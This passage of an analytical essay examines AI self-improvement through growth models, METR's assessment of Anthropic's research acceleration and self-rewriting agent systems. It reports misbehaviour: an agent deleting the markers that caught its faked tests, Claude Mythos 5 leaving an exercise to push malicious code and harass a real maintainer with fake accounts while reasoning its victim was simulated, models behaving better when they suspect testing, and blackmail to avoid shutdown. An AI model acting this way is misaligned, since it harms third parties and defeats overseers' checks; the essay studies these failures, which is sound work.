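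In Naam's view, much of the outside help is resources. He argues that progress gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to maintain it. On this account, chip factories, power stations and investors are as much a part of the improvement process as the models. Naam still expects very rapid progress. He also says he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data are needed. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, was undecided and doubted that the answer mattered much in practice, since the AI of 2040 would "look godlike" with or without an explosion.

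In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks the more basic question of what the "self" in self-improvement is. Any self-improvement loop needs a signal that indicates whether a change was an improvement, and something that acts on that signal. Salvaggio cites a technical paper's observation that anyone who automates a loop is claiming that this signal can replace human judgement. The claim is often true for code, which programs can test automatically. Developers now train models directly on tasks that a computer can check, which explains much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. This progress does not show that the models have improved equally at the parts of research that a computer cannot check.

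Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. Each pass amplifies the last until there is only noise. The agents in a group usually have the same training, so they tend to settle on the same tasks. Something has to supply variety. Salvaggio thinks people could automate the supply of variety too, but that doing so is a very different job from having many agents work on problems that are marked automatically.

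What counts as part of the self-improving system can therefore differ from one task to another. The system may consist of only a model and its tests when the model speeds up a piece of code, but when a laboratory decides which line of research to abandon, the system still includes the people making that decision.

Salvaggio's main evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. The experimenters gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had to design a study for each question, carry it out and evaluate the results without seeing the original paper. The scientists who had written the papers then graded the work. The agents could do the engineering, but they made poor use of feedback and did not start again when an approach had clearly failed.

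Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, cite the same experiment as an early result of their own project, so the two sources count as one piece of evidence. They report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. They see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones, and they plan to repeat the test regularly as models improve. The result shows that people still supplied essential judgement in mid-2026, but not how long that will last.

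Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions about AI by two questions: whether people take seriously its power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects. Many heads of AI companies take only the power seriously, as do some of their strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. People who take only the obstacles seriously want to fit AI into existing institutions. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously, expecting capabilities to keep improving quickly but thinking that people and organisations will set the pace of change.

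In their example from medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They think the discussion should also cover how to make trials faster. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to visions of AI as something like a separate species in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

The obstacles in this argument mostly affect what happens after an AI has improved. Hospitals and courts may take years to adopt a new system, but the company that built it can use it to design the next one the same day. Slow adoption would limit a seed AI's early effects on the world, and perhaps the income that pays for its computers, but it would not necessarily stop self-improvement inside the company.

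### A company and its models as the seed

This suggests a view between Yudkowsky's and Hanson's, in which the seed is a company together with its models. Hanson's UberTool was already a company. In a present-day version, the models write code and run experiments, the staff choose directions and judge results, and the company raises money and buys chips. Together they can build a better successor, which none of them could do alone. This is the indirect kind of self-improvement that Yampolskiy described.

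*Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) describes an industry that partly fits this reading. Two or perhaps three laboratories are becoming an oligopoly, with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. Lambert accepts that self-improvement is real but thinks it is lossy. He expects a year or more of rapid progress, but not a fast takeoff.

An oligopoly is more concentrated than Hanson's account suggests. In *How lumpy AI services?*, Hanson (2019) recalls that Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to take over each industry and the monopolists to merge into a few giant firms. He compares this to the common belief that war naturally ends in a single empire. An oligopoly of two or three firms still has no single leader, and each firm can lose its lead to the others. But these firms have fewer competitors who could learn from them.

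Whether one company could pull away depends largely on how well it keeps its secrets. Hanson argued that farming and industry spread relatively evenly because information leaked easily. Today's companies try to prevent leaks. According to Salvaggio, when the research organisation METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the published report, saying it might help competitors. In 2008, Hanson suggested that if a takeoff lasted two years and became visible after one, the world would have a year to stop it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unprecedented.

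This reading also changes what it means for the seed to have a goal. Unlike a realistic agent, a company does not judge every change by one fixed standard, because its managers, employees, investors and customers want different things. Its staff can notice that a model is pursuing the wrong thing and retrain it. That protection shrinks as the models do more of the checking. If the staff approve changes they no longer understand, the models will be making the decisions, even though the company will still be legally responsible.

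### What this means for safety

A single seed would need good goals before its takeoff. If improvement is spread across many systems, there is no single deadline. Developers can learn from one another's mistakes, and people can change the rules as they learn more. Hanson has used this as a reason not to hurry. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, since people would know more about the problem later. That advice has less force now that researchers can study systems that do some of the work of building their successors.

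Having many systems lowers some risks and raises others. Suppose there are ten, each with an independent 10 percent chance of having dangerous goals. The chance that all ten are dangerous is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 65 percent (1 minus 0.9 to the power of 10). The first figure matters if the good systems can restrain a bad one, and the second matters if one bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe. If the ten are copies of the same model, they probably share its flaws, so both figures are closer to 10 percent.

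Hanson would rely on law to restrain AI developers. He wrote that a society should let people keep pit bulls only if the owners can pay for any harm the dogs do, and that AI developers should likewise have to show they can pay for any harm their systems do, perhaps by buying insurance. Developers and insurers who feared large claims would test the systems and slow down where necessary. This could work well for ordinary accidents, but it gives less protection against a disaster that no insurer could pay for or that left nobody to make a claim.

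Yudkowsky's strongest point against this picture is that even if no AI outgrew the other AIs, all of them together could outgrow people. He added that AIs that did not care about these slow and defenceless humans would then gain by agreeing to cut them out of the system. Hanson answered that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that destroying humanity while preserving those institutions would be far from easy. History gives only limited support to this hope, since legal systems have often protected some people's property while denying property rights to others. Hanson's argument is most convincing while people still own or produce things that AIs need.

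Many systems are also harder to stop than one, because there is no single machine to confine or switch off. If one developer pauses, another may simply overtake it. Hanson suggested that developers who feared being left behind could exchange shares, so that each would benefit if another won. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to depend on aligning every model or on limiting control of the technology to a few groups. They want society to become better able to withstand and recover from harm. They call this resilience the most neglected defence.

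A government can more easily inspect a company or order it to stop, because the company has directors, known premises and large data centres. But those directors have strong commercial reasons to continue, and they may know much more about their models than the inspectors do.

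## Evidence on whether AI coding and research skill feeds on itself

AI can help build better AI without setting off an intelligence explosion. Each improvement makes the artificial researchers more productive, but it also uses up an idea, and the next one may take more work to find. In a small growth model, much depends on which effect is stronger.

### A model of the loop

Let *C* be all the research effort that people and machines have so far put into AI software, and let *A* be the quality of that software, with

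A = C^r

Quality here means efficiency, so software that is twice as good reaches the same ability with half the computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months.

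The exponent *r*, the returns parameter, is the number of times software quality doubles each time total research effort doubles. Doubling the effort makes the software four times as good if *r* is 2, but only about 1.6 times as good if *r* is 0.7.

Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as good does research twice as fast, so *C* grows at a rate proportional to *A*. To double *A*, total effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the effort also accumulates twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

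If the first doubling takes 12 months and *r* = 2, the next two take about 8.5 and 6 months, and the endless series adds up to about 41 months. Real software cannot double in quality infinitely often, so something outside the model, such as a physical limit on efficiency, would have to stop the process within about three and a half years. With the same first doubling and *r* = 0.7, the next two take about 16 and 22 months, and the software keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly.

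The dividing line is *r* = 1, where every doubling takes 12 months. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as good, take 10 years at *r* = 1, a little over three years at *r* = 2, and about 53 years at *r* = 0.7.

### Why chips and people change the result

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this the problem of "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and introduced it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the pile led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons were released later, as fission products decayed. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to produce that 1.0006 average on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

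An AI can use better software at once but has to wait for a factory to make better chips. This resembles the difference between prompt and delayed neutrons in the pile, though Yudkowsky did not offer the pile as evidence about AI. In his fast scenario, the AI can reinvest its gains without new factories. In his slow scenario, which he tentatively attributed to Hanson, AI speeds up growth across the economy, and people have some time to react. A third possibility is a "fizzle", in which each further gain takes exponentially more work. Naam's series of gains, each a fifth as large as the last, is an example.

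Chips matter even to a company that only wants better software, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the computing power available for experiments. If the chips are fixed, software that is twice as good speeds up research by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Putting this into the growth model gives the following times, in months, for the first three doublings:

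| *r* | If research needs only AI labour | If experiments also need a fixed stock of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | 12, 11.6, 11.2 |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 12, 16.4, 22.4 |
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22 | 12, 22, 41 |

With a fixed supply of chips, progress accelerates only if *r* is above about 1.8, and at *r* = 2 it barely accelerates. The exponents are uncertain, though. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace research compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two versions of its model gave very different results. Much may depend on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, because better software lets the same chips run more of them.

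Tasks that AI cannot do impose a different kind of limit. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research as a whole can go at most ten times as fast, however fast AI does the rest. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Near the limit, better AI barely speeds up research, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the last. That factor is 1.41 even at *r* = 2, and the doublings would keep getting longer until AI learned the remaining tasks or the company hired more people.

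Cunningham and colleagues combine these effects into one condition by adding the strengths of two feedback loops. In the first, better software makes further improvements easier or harder to find. In the second, better software makes AI more capable, which lets it find improvements faster. They measure each loop as an elasticity, the percentage change in the rate of improvement that follows from a 1 percent change in software quality. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or chips.

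In the simple model, the elasticities are 1 − 1/*r* for the difficulty of finding ideas and 1 for the help from AI. Their sum is 1.5 at *r* = 2 and about 0.57 at *r* = 0.7. Greenblatt's exponent for labour lowers the elasticity for the help from AI to 0.55, which reduces the sum at *r* = 2 to 1.05. The sum can also change as research goes on, so an acceleration that sustains itself for a while may still stop.

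Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of how close AI progress is to sustaining its own acceleration. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems). Each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggested that the actual gain had been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, and that it was rising.

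By this estimate, the loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong, a much smaller gap than the factor of 5 to 10 in Naam's model. Both estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. Two of the paper's economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, called their calibration "very loose" in a July note for METR (2026). They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks they considered and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

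### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent over eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news account of the assessment.

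METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval does not cover every uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested the estimate might be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

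Much of the case also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be consistent with progress that jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Including the unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration much more likely, and the most recent of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

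METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times the old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Other factors have sped up progress before. Epoch AI, which publishes the original index, found that several measures of AI ability began rising faster in 2024, when companies introduced models trained to reason at length before answering.

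Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent figure for AI's share. Companies use training compute to train their models and research compute to test ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more research compute. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for this lowers AI's share to under half.

Under Greenblatt's formula, progress goes 1.83 times as fast if AI triples the effective labour and nothing else changes, and 3 times as fast if the company also triples its research compute. Labour's share of the speedup is about 42 percent (0.83 of the extra 2) if labour is counted first and 68 percent if compute is counted first, because each makes the other more useful. No single percentage is therefore correct. The disagreement still matters in practice, because a loop that needs ever more chips will slow down if the company cannot get them.

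METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic told METR of "signs of life" suggesting this might change soon. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year.

The weakest point is that the public can examine the benchmark calculation but has to trust METR's judgement on how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of software progress and details of bottlenecks. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

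### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Progress in AI comes partly from better software and partly from larger training runs. If the runs keep growing at their old rate, any acceleration has to come from software. If software used to account for half of all progress, it has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If it used to account for two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers a range of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate and AI's share.

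Software progress in turn depends on more than labour. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, software progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. That multiple has to keep growing to maintain the new pace, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra's rough guess for the present is 10, equivalent to giving each researcher ten days of work for every calendar day.

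Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12, close to Cotra's figure. But such reports have a poor record. In an early 2025 experiment, METR found that open-source programmers took 19 percent *longer* on tasks when they could use AI. In February, METR (2026) reported later trials that pointed to time savings of 18 percent for programmers from the original group and 4 percent for new recruits, though neither result ruled out zero. METR thought the true savings could be much higher, because these trials missed some of the programmers and tasks that AI helps most. It also warned that programmers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

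Greenblatt had put the speed-up far lower in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. His best guess, made with low confidence, was that AI made staff about 1.55 times as fast. He calculated that a true fourfold speed-up would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, which roughly agrees with Cotra's arithmetic. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If METR is right, Greenblatt, a well-informed sceptic, underestimated how much AI speeds up its own development.

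Cotra argues that if acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". A doubled pace over one year doesn't show that acceleration is compounding, because it could be the early part of either an explosion or a one-off gain. Suppose research effort had been growing steadily and a new tool suddenly tripled it, once. Progress would at first be three times as fast, then drift back towards its old rate as the extra effort used up ideas. In the growth model, this happens at any value of *r*, provided that the tool itself does not keep improving.

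To tell these apart, researchers would need to know whether the pace is still rising and whether better AI is the reason. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 does not establish either, because it came from adding models to the same calculation and is well within the margin of error.

### What the models do inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reports that by May, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had written more than 80 percent of the code that staff added to the company's main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

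Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) used a standard economic model to estimate what the gain might be. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI multiplies their code by 8, the model gives an overall speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If half of it were unnecessary, the same formula would give 4^0.5, or 2.

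Anthropic also polled 130 research staff in March. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Anthropic had used an earlier staff survey in a February report to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised that survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

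In a better-controlled test, Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

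The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so a real training run probably would not become 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more informative because the task stayed the same. It is strong evidence that AI has become much better at AI research in which someone else sets the goal and a computer can measure success.

Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic selected 129 points in real research sessions where the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then decided whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

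The test favours the models because it uses only moments at which the researcher had chosen poorly. In a separate set of 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The original sample of 129 moments is also small enough that chance alone could easily shift either of its percentages by 8 points. The test therefore gives some evidence that models' research judgement is improving, but none that it is better than a researcher's overall.

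Anthropic's agents have also carried out a whole research project, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

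Anthropic sorts its staff's everyday coding sessions with Claude by difficulty, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems where even the engineer is unsure what the answer should look like. Claude succeeded in 76 percent of the open-ended sessions in May 2026, up from 26 percent six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting one as a success only if Claude clearly completed the task without needing correction. Because staff choose which tasks to give Claude, a change in their choices can also change the success rate.

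By Amdahl's law, the parts of the work that AI has not sped up will increasingly limit the overall pace. Anthropic reports that its engineers now produce so much code that human review has already become a bottleneck. The company has automated some of the review, and found that its automatic reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chat service.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

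Outside the companies' main training work, researchers have built small systems that carry out the whole self-improvement loop without people. Most change only the code around a model. A coding agent consists of a language model and code that gives it instructions, tools and ways of checking its work. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues described in 2025, the agent edits its own surrounding code.

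The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has it study its failures and propose a change to its own code, and then tests the new version on programming problems. Versions that still work go into the archive, even if they score worse than their parents, because a later version may build on them. The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test that uses real bugs from open-source projects, rose from 20 to 50 percent.

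The language model never changed. The agent got better at using the intelligence it had, as a person might with better tools and habits, but it could not increase that intelligence. The Huxley-Gödel Machine has the same limit, though it chooses which versions to develop further by how well their descendants perform rather than by their own scores.

Another kind of program changes how a model is trained. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an online essay, describes a loop called autoresearch, in which an agent changes the training code of a small model, tests the change, and keeps it only if the model learns faster. The agent kept 20 of about 700 changes. Together they cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by 11 percent, and they also worked on a model twice as deep. The loop produces better-trained networks, but the agent proposing the changes does not get smarter. For the improvement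 to feed on itself, somebody would have to use the improved methods to train the next agent.

The essay also warns that such a loop will exploit any flaw in the measure it is optimising. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports an example. When asked to stop faking test runs, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers researchers used to detect the faking. The score can therefore keep rising after real progress has stopped, and people who rely on it would be slow to notice.

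So far, only the companies combine all the steps, and people are still involved. Their systems fit the third of Yudkowsky's stages of self-improvement, since new kinds of improvement still come from people's work. Measured by share of the work, the systems are already past the fourth stage on tasks like the training speed-up, since Claude does better than a skilled person. No published result shows a system that regularly finds new kinds of improvement because of its own earlier changes.

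### Narrow tasks and interested witnesses

Nearly all of these results come from tasks with a clear measure of success. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that METR had measured well-specified tasks. METR considers the link between performance on such tasks and broader ability uncertain. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

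Even when fixes by recent AI agents pass SWE-bench's tests, the people who maintain the software projects would reject about half of them, according to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*. Anthropic reports that the length of software tasks its models can complete rose from four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. The gain was about 22-fold in the first year and 8-fold in the second, so the figures for these three models alone do not show an acceleration. Anthropic also claims, based on a longer record, that the doubling time has fallen from seven months to four.

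The strength of this objection depends on what AI research consists of. Favaro and Clark argue that great new ideas are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a system could speed up AI research a great deal with only the skills that these tests measure. Cunningham and colleagues' model allows for this possibility, since the loop can run on a narrow set of research skills while AI's broader abilities and economic effects grow much more slowly.

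They also describe the opposite case, in which the loop stalls because AI becomes excellent at some kinds of optimisation but not at the other kinds of improvement that progress requires. The experiment with unpublished NeurIPS papers, in which experts rejected the agents' research, supports this possibility, but those agents worked without people. A company can get a large speed-up from the same agents if it has enough people to supply the missing judgement.

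Companies also have financial interests in the results, and these can conflict. A company raising money benefits if people believe its models will soon build better ones. The same company may have promised extra safeguards once AI doubles the pace of its research, which gives it a reason to stay just below that threshold.

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was not false, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

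METR's independence from Anthropic makes its assessment more credible, but that independence is limited. Anthropic did not pay METR, though it gave METR free use of its models for the work. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also admits that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. These limits don't justify dismissing the assessment, which reached a conclusion that Anthropic had publicly denied three months earlier, but they are a reason for a second group to repeat it using public data.

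### A measurement that would settle it

Cunningham and colleagues would most like companies to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. With several years of such data, economists could estimate the strength of the loop much better. But they would still have trouble separating the effect of better AI from that of more chips and more people, because all three increase at the same time.

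An experiment could separate them. A company would take an older model and a newer one, and two versions of its training software from the same two dates. It would give each model each version in turn, with the same chips and the same amount of time but no human help, and measure how much more efficient the software became. The results might look like this:

| | Starting from the older software | Starting from the newer software |
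|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% better | 12% better |
| Newer model | 40% better | 24% better |

In this invented example, the newer model is twice as good at research, but further improvements are harder to find, so each model achieves only 60 percent as much with the newer software as with the older. The relevant comparison is between the older model on the older software, which gains 20 percent, and the newer model on the newer software, which gains 24 percent. Progress is speeding up with no increase in staff or chips, so the loop sustains itself. If the newer model gained only 16 percent on the newer software, the loop would be running down, even if the model did very well on other tests.

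The company would have to repeat the experiment with each new generation of models, because the answer could change. It would also have to use training runs large enough for the improvements to carry over to its best models, and test the resulting models on research problems that neither the old nor the new system had seen. This would take chips away from its products and research for weeks at a time, and no company has published results from such an experiment.

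## Evidence on whether good values are learned and passed on

Models that help build their successors could pass on their values as well as their skills. Experiments on recent models have tested whether a model that knows an act is harmful refrains from it, whether training in good values carries over to new situations, and whether a model's traits pass to a successor trained on its output.

### When a model knows that an act is harmful

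The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, found evidence on the first of these by accident. In July 2026, it was testing whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute ran such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what a model can do. In the most serious case, the model went outside the exercise, tried to get malicious code into a real software project, and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs.

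During the attack, the model described its targets as simulated characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better evidence should have corrected it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident with simulated tools that could not reach the internet. On a long task, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 steps or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

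After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The added facts changed the model's answers but not its conduct, whereas an explicit instruction stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. A lack of knowledge alone cannot explain this. Either a lack of concern or a lack of attention could, since a direct question makes a model think about harm and a difficult technical task may not. Depending on the model, 43 to 89 percent of the runs in which it attacked contained no explicit reasoning about harm to real people. A seed AI that can recognise harm but seldom looks for it while working would be little safer than one that cannot recognise it.

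The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were also poor. For example, it noticed that the software project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who used such an assistant would have left the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid. Every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the model to continue. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

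A false belief that a victim isn't real does not make an attack fail, so a model has no practical reason to correct it. This is an exception to the argument, made by critics of Loosemore, that a system with a bad goal would still correct its factual mistakes because mistakes make plans fail. A model that doesn't care about its victims can therefore stay wrong about whether they are real. The false belief can also mislead anyone who checks the model by reading its reasoning. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

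### What the newer models did

In the replays, six of the seven models tested, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked even though they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

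Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Each exercise had a permitted target and began with a history of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers measured how often a model tried to deliver an attack to somebody outside the exercise, and what reason it gave in its reasoning when it did not:

| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for not doing so |
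|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |

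GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mainly expected the attack to be impractical and might have tried an easier one. Anthropic's newer models behaved far better than Mythos 5, but OpenAI's models attacked more often with each version. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

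XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news account, reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer Claude models improved because of better training or greater awareness of being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer models considered this much more often. Suppose a model attacks in 60 percent of runs when it does not suspect an alignment test and never attacks when it does. If it comes to suspect a test in 98 percent of runs, its measured attack rate falls to 1.2 percent without any change in its values. The UK researchers therefore would not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

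If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it knows what people want but isn't reliably motivated by it. Nobody has shown that the newer Claude models are like this, and a model can recognise a test and still have good values. All these results come from cybersecurity exercises, where the assigned task is to attack something and simulated people are common. The researchers turned off the filters that would normally block such work. Models might respect limits better in ordinary jobs, where they have less reason to think that a person is simulated.

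### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

Anthropic had dealt with a related failure in its earlier Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional workplace scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes this largely to a gap in the models' safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, with no examples of an AI using tools to act by itself. In unfamiliar situations, the models seem to have fallen back on what they had learned from their original training text, which included science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one scenario when the researchers gave the AI in the story a name other than Claude.

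The researchers trained copies of Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. They then tested each copy on dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Additional training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| An AI declines to misbehave in similar dilemmas (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
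| The same, with the AI also reasoning about its values | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind (about 85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| An AI advises people on their own ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | 1% or less |

The advice examples are the best evidence that values can carry over. In training, the AI only advised a person who faced the dilemma, while in the test the AI faced the dilemma itself and could act. This training also achieved its effect with about one twenty-eighth of the data in the largest set of near-copies of the test.

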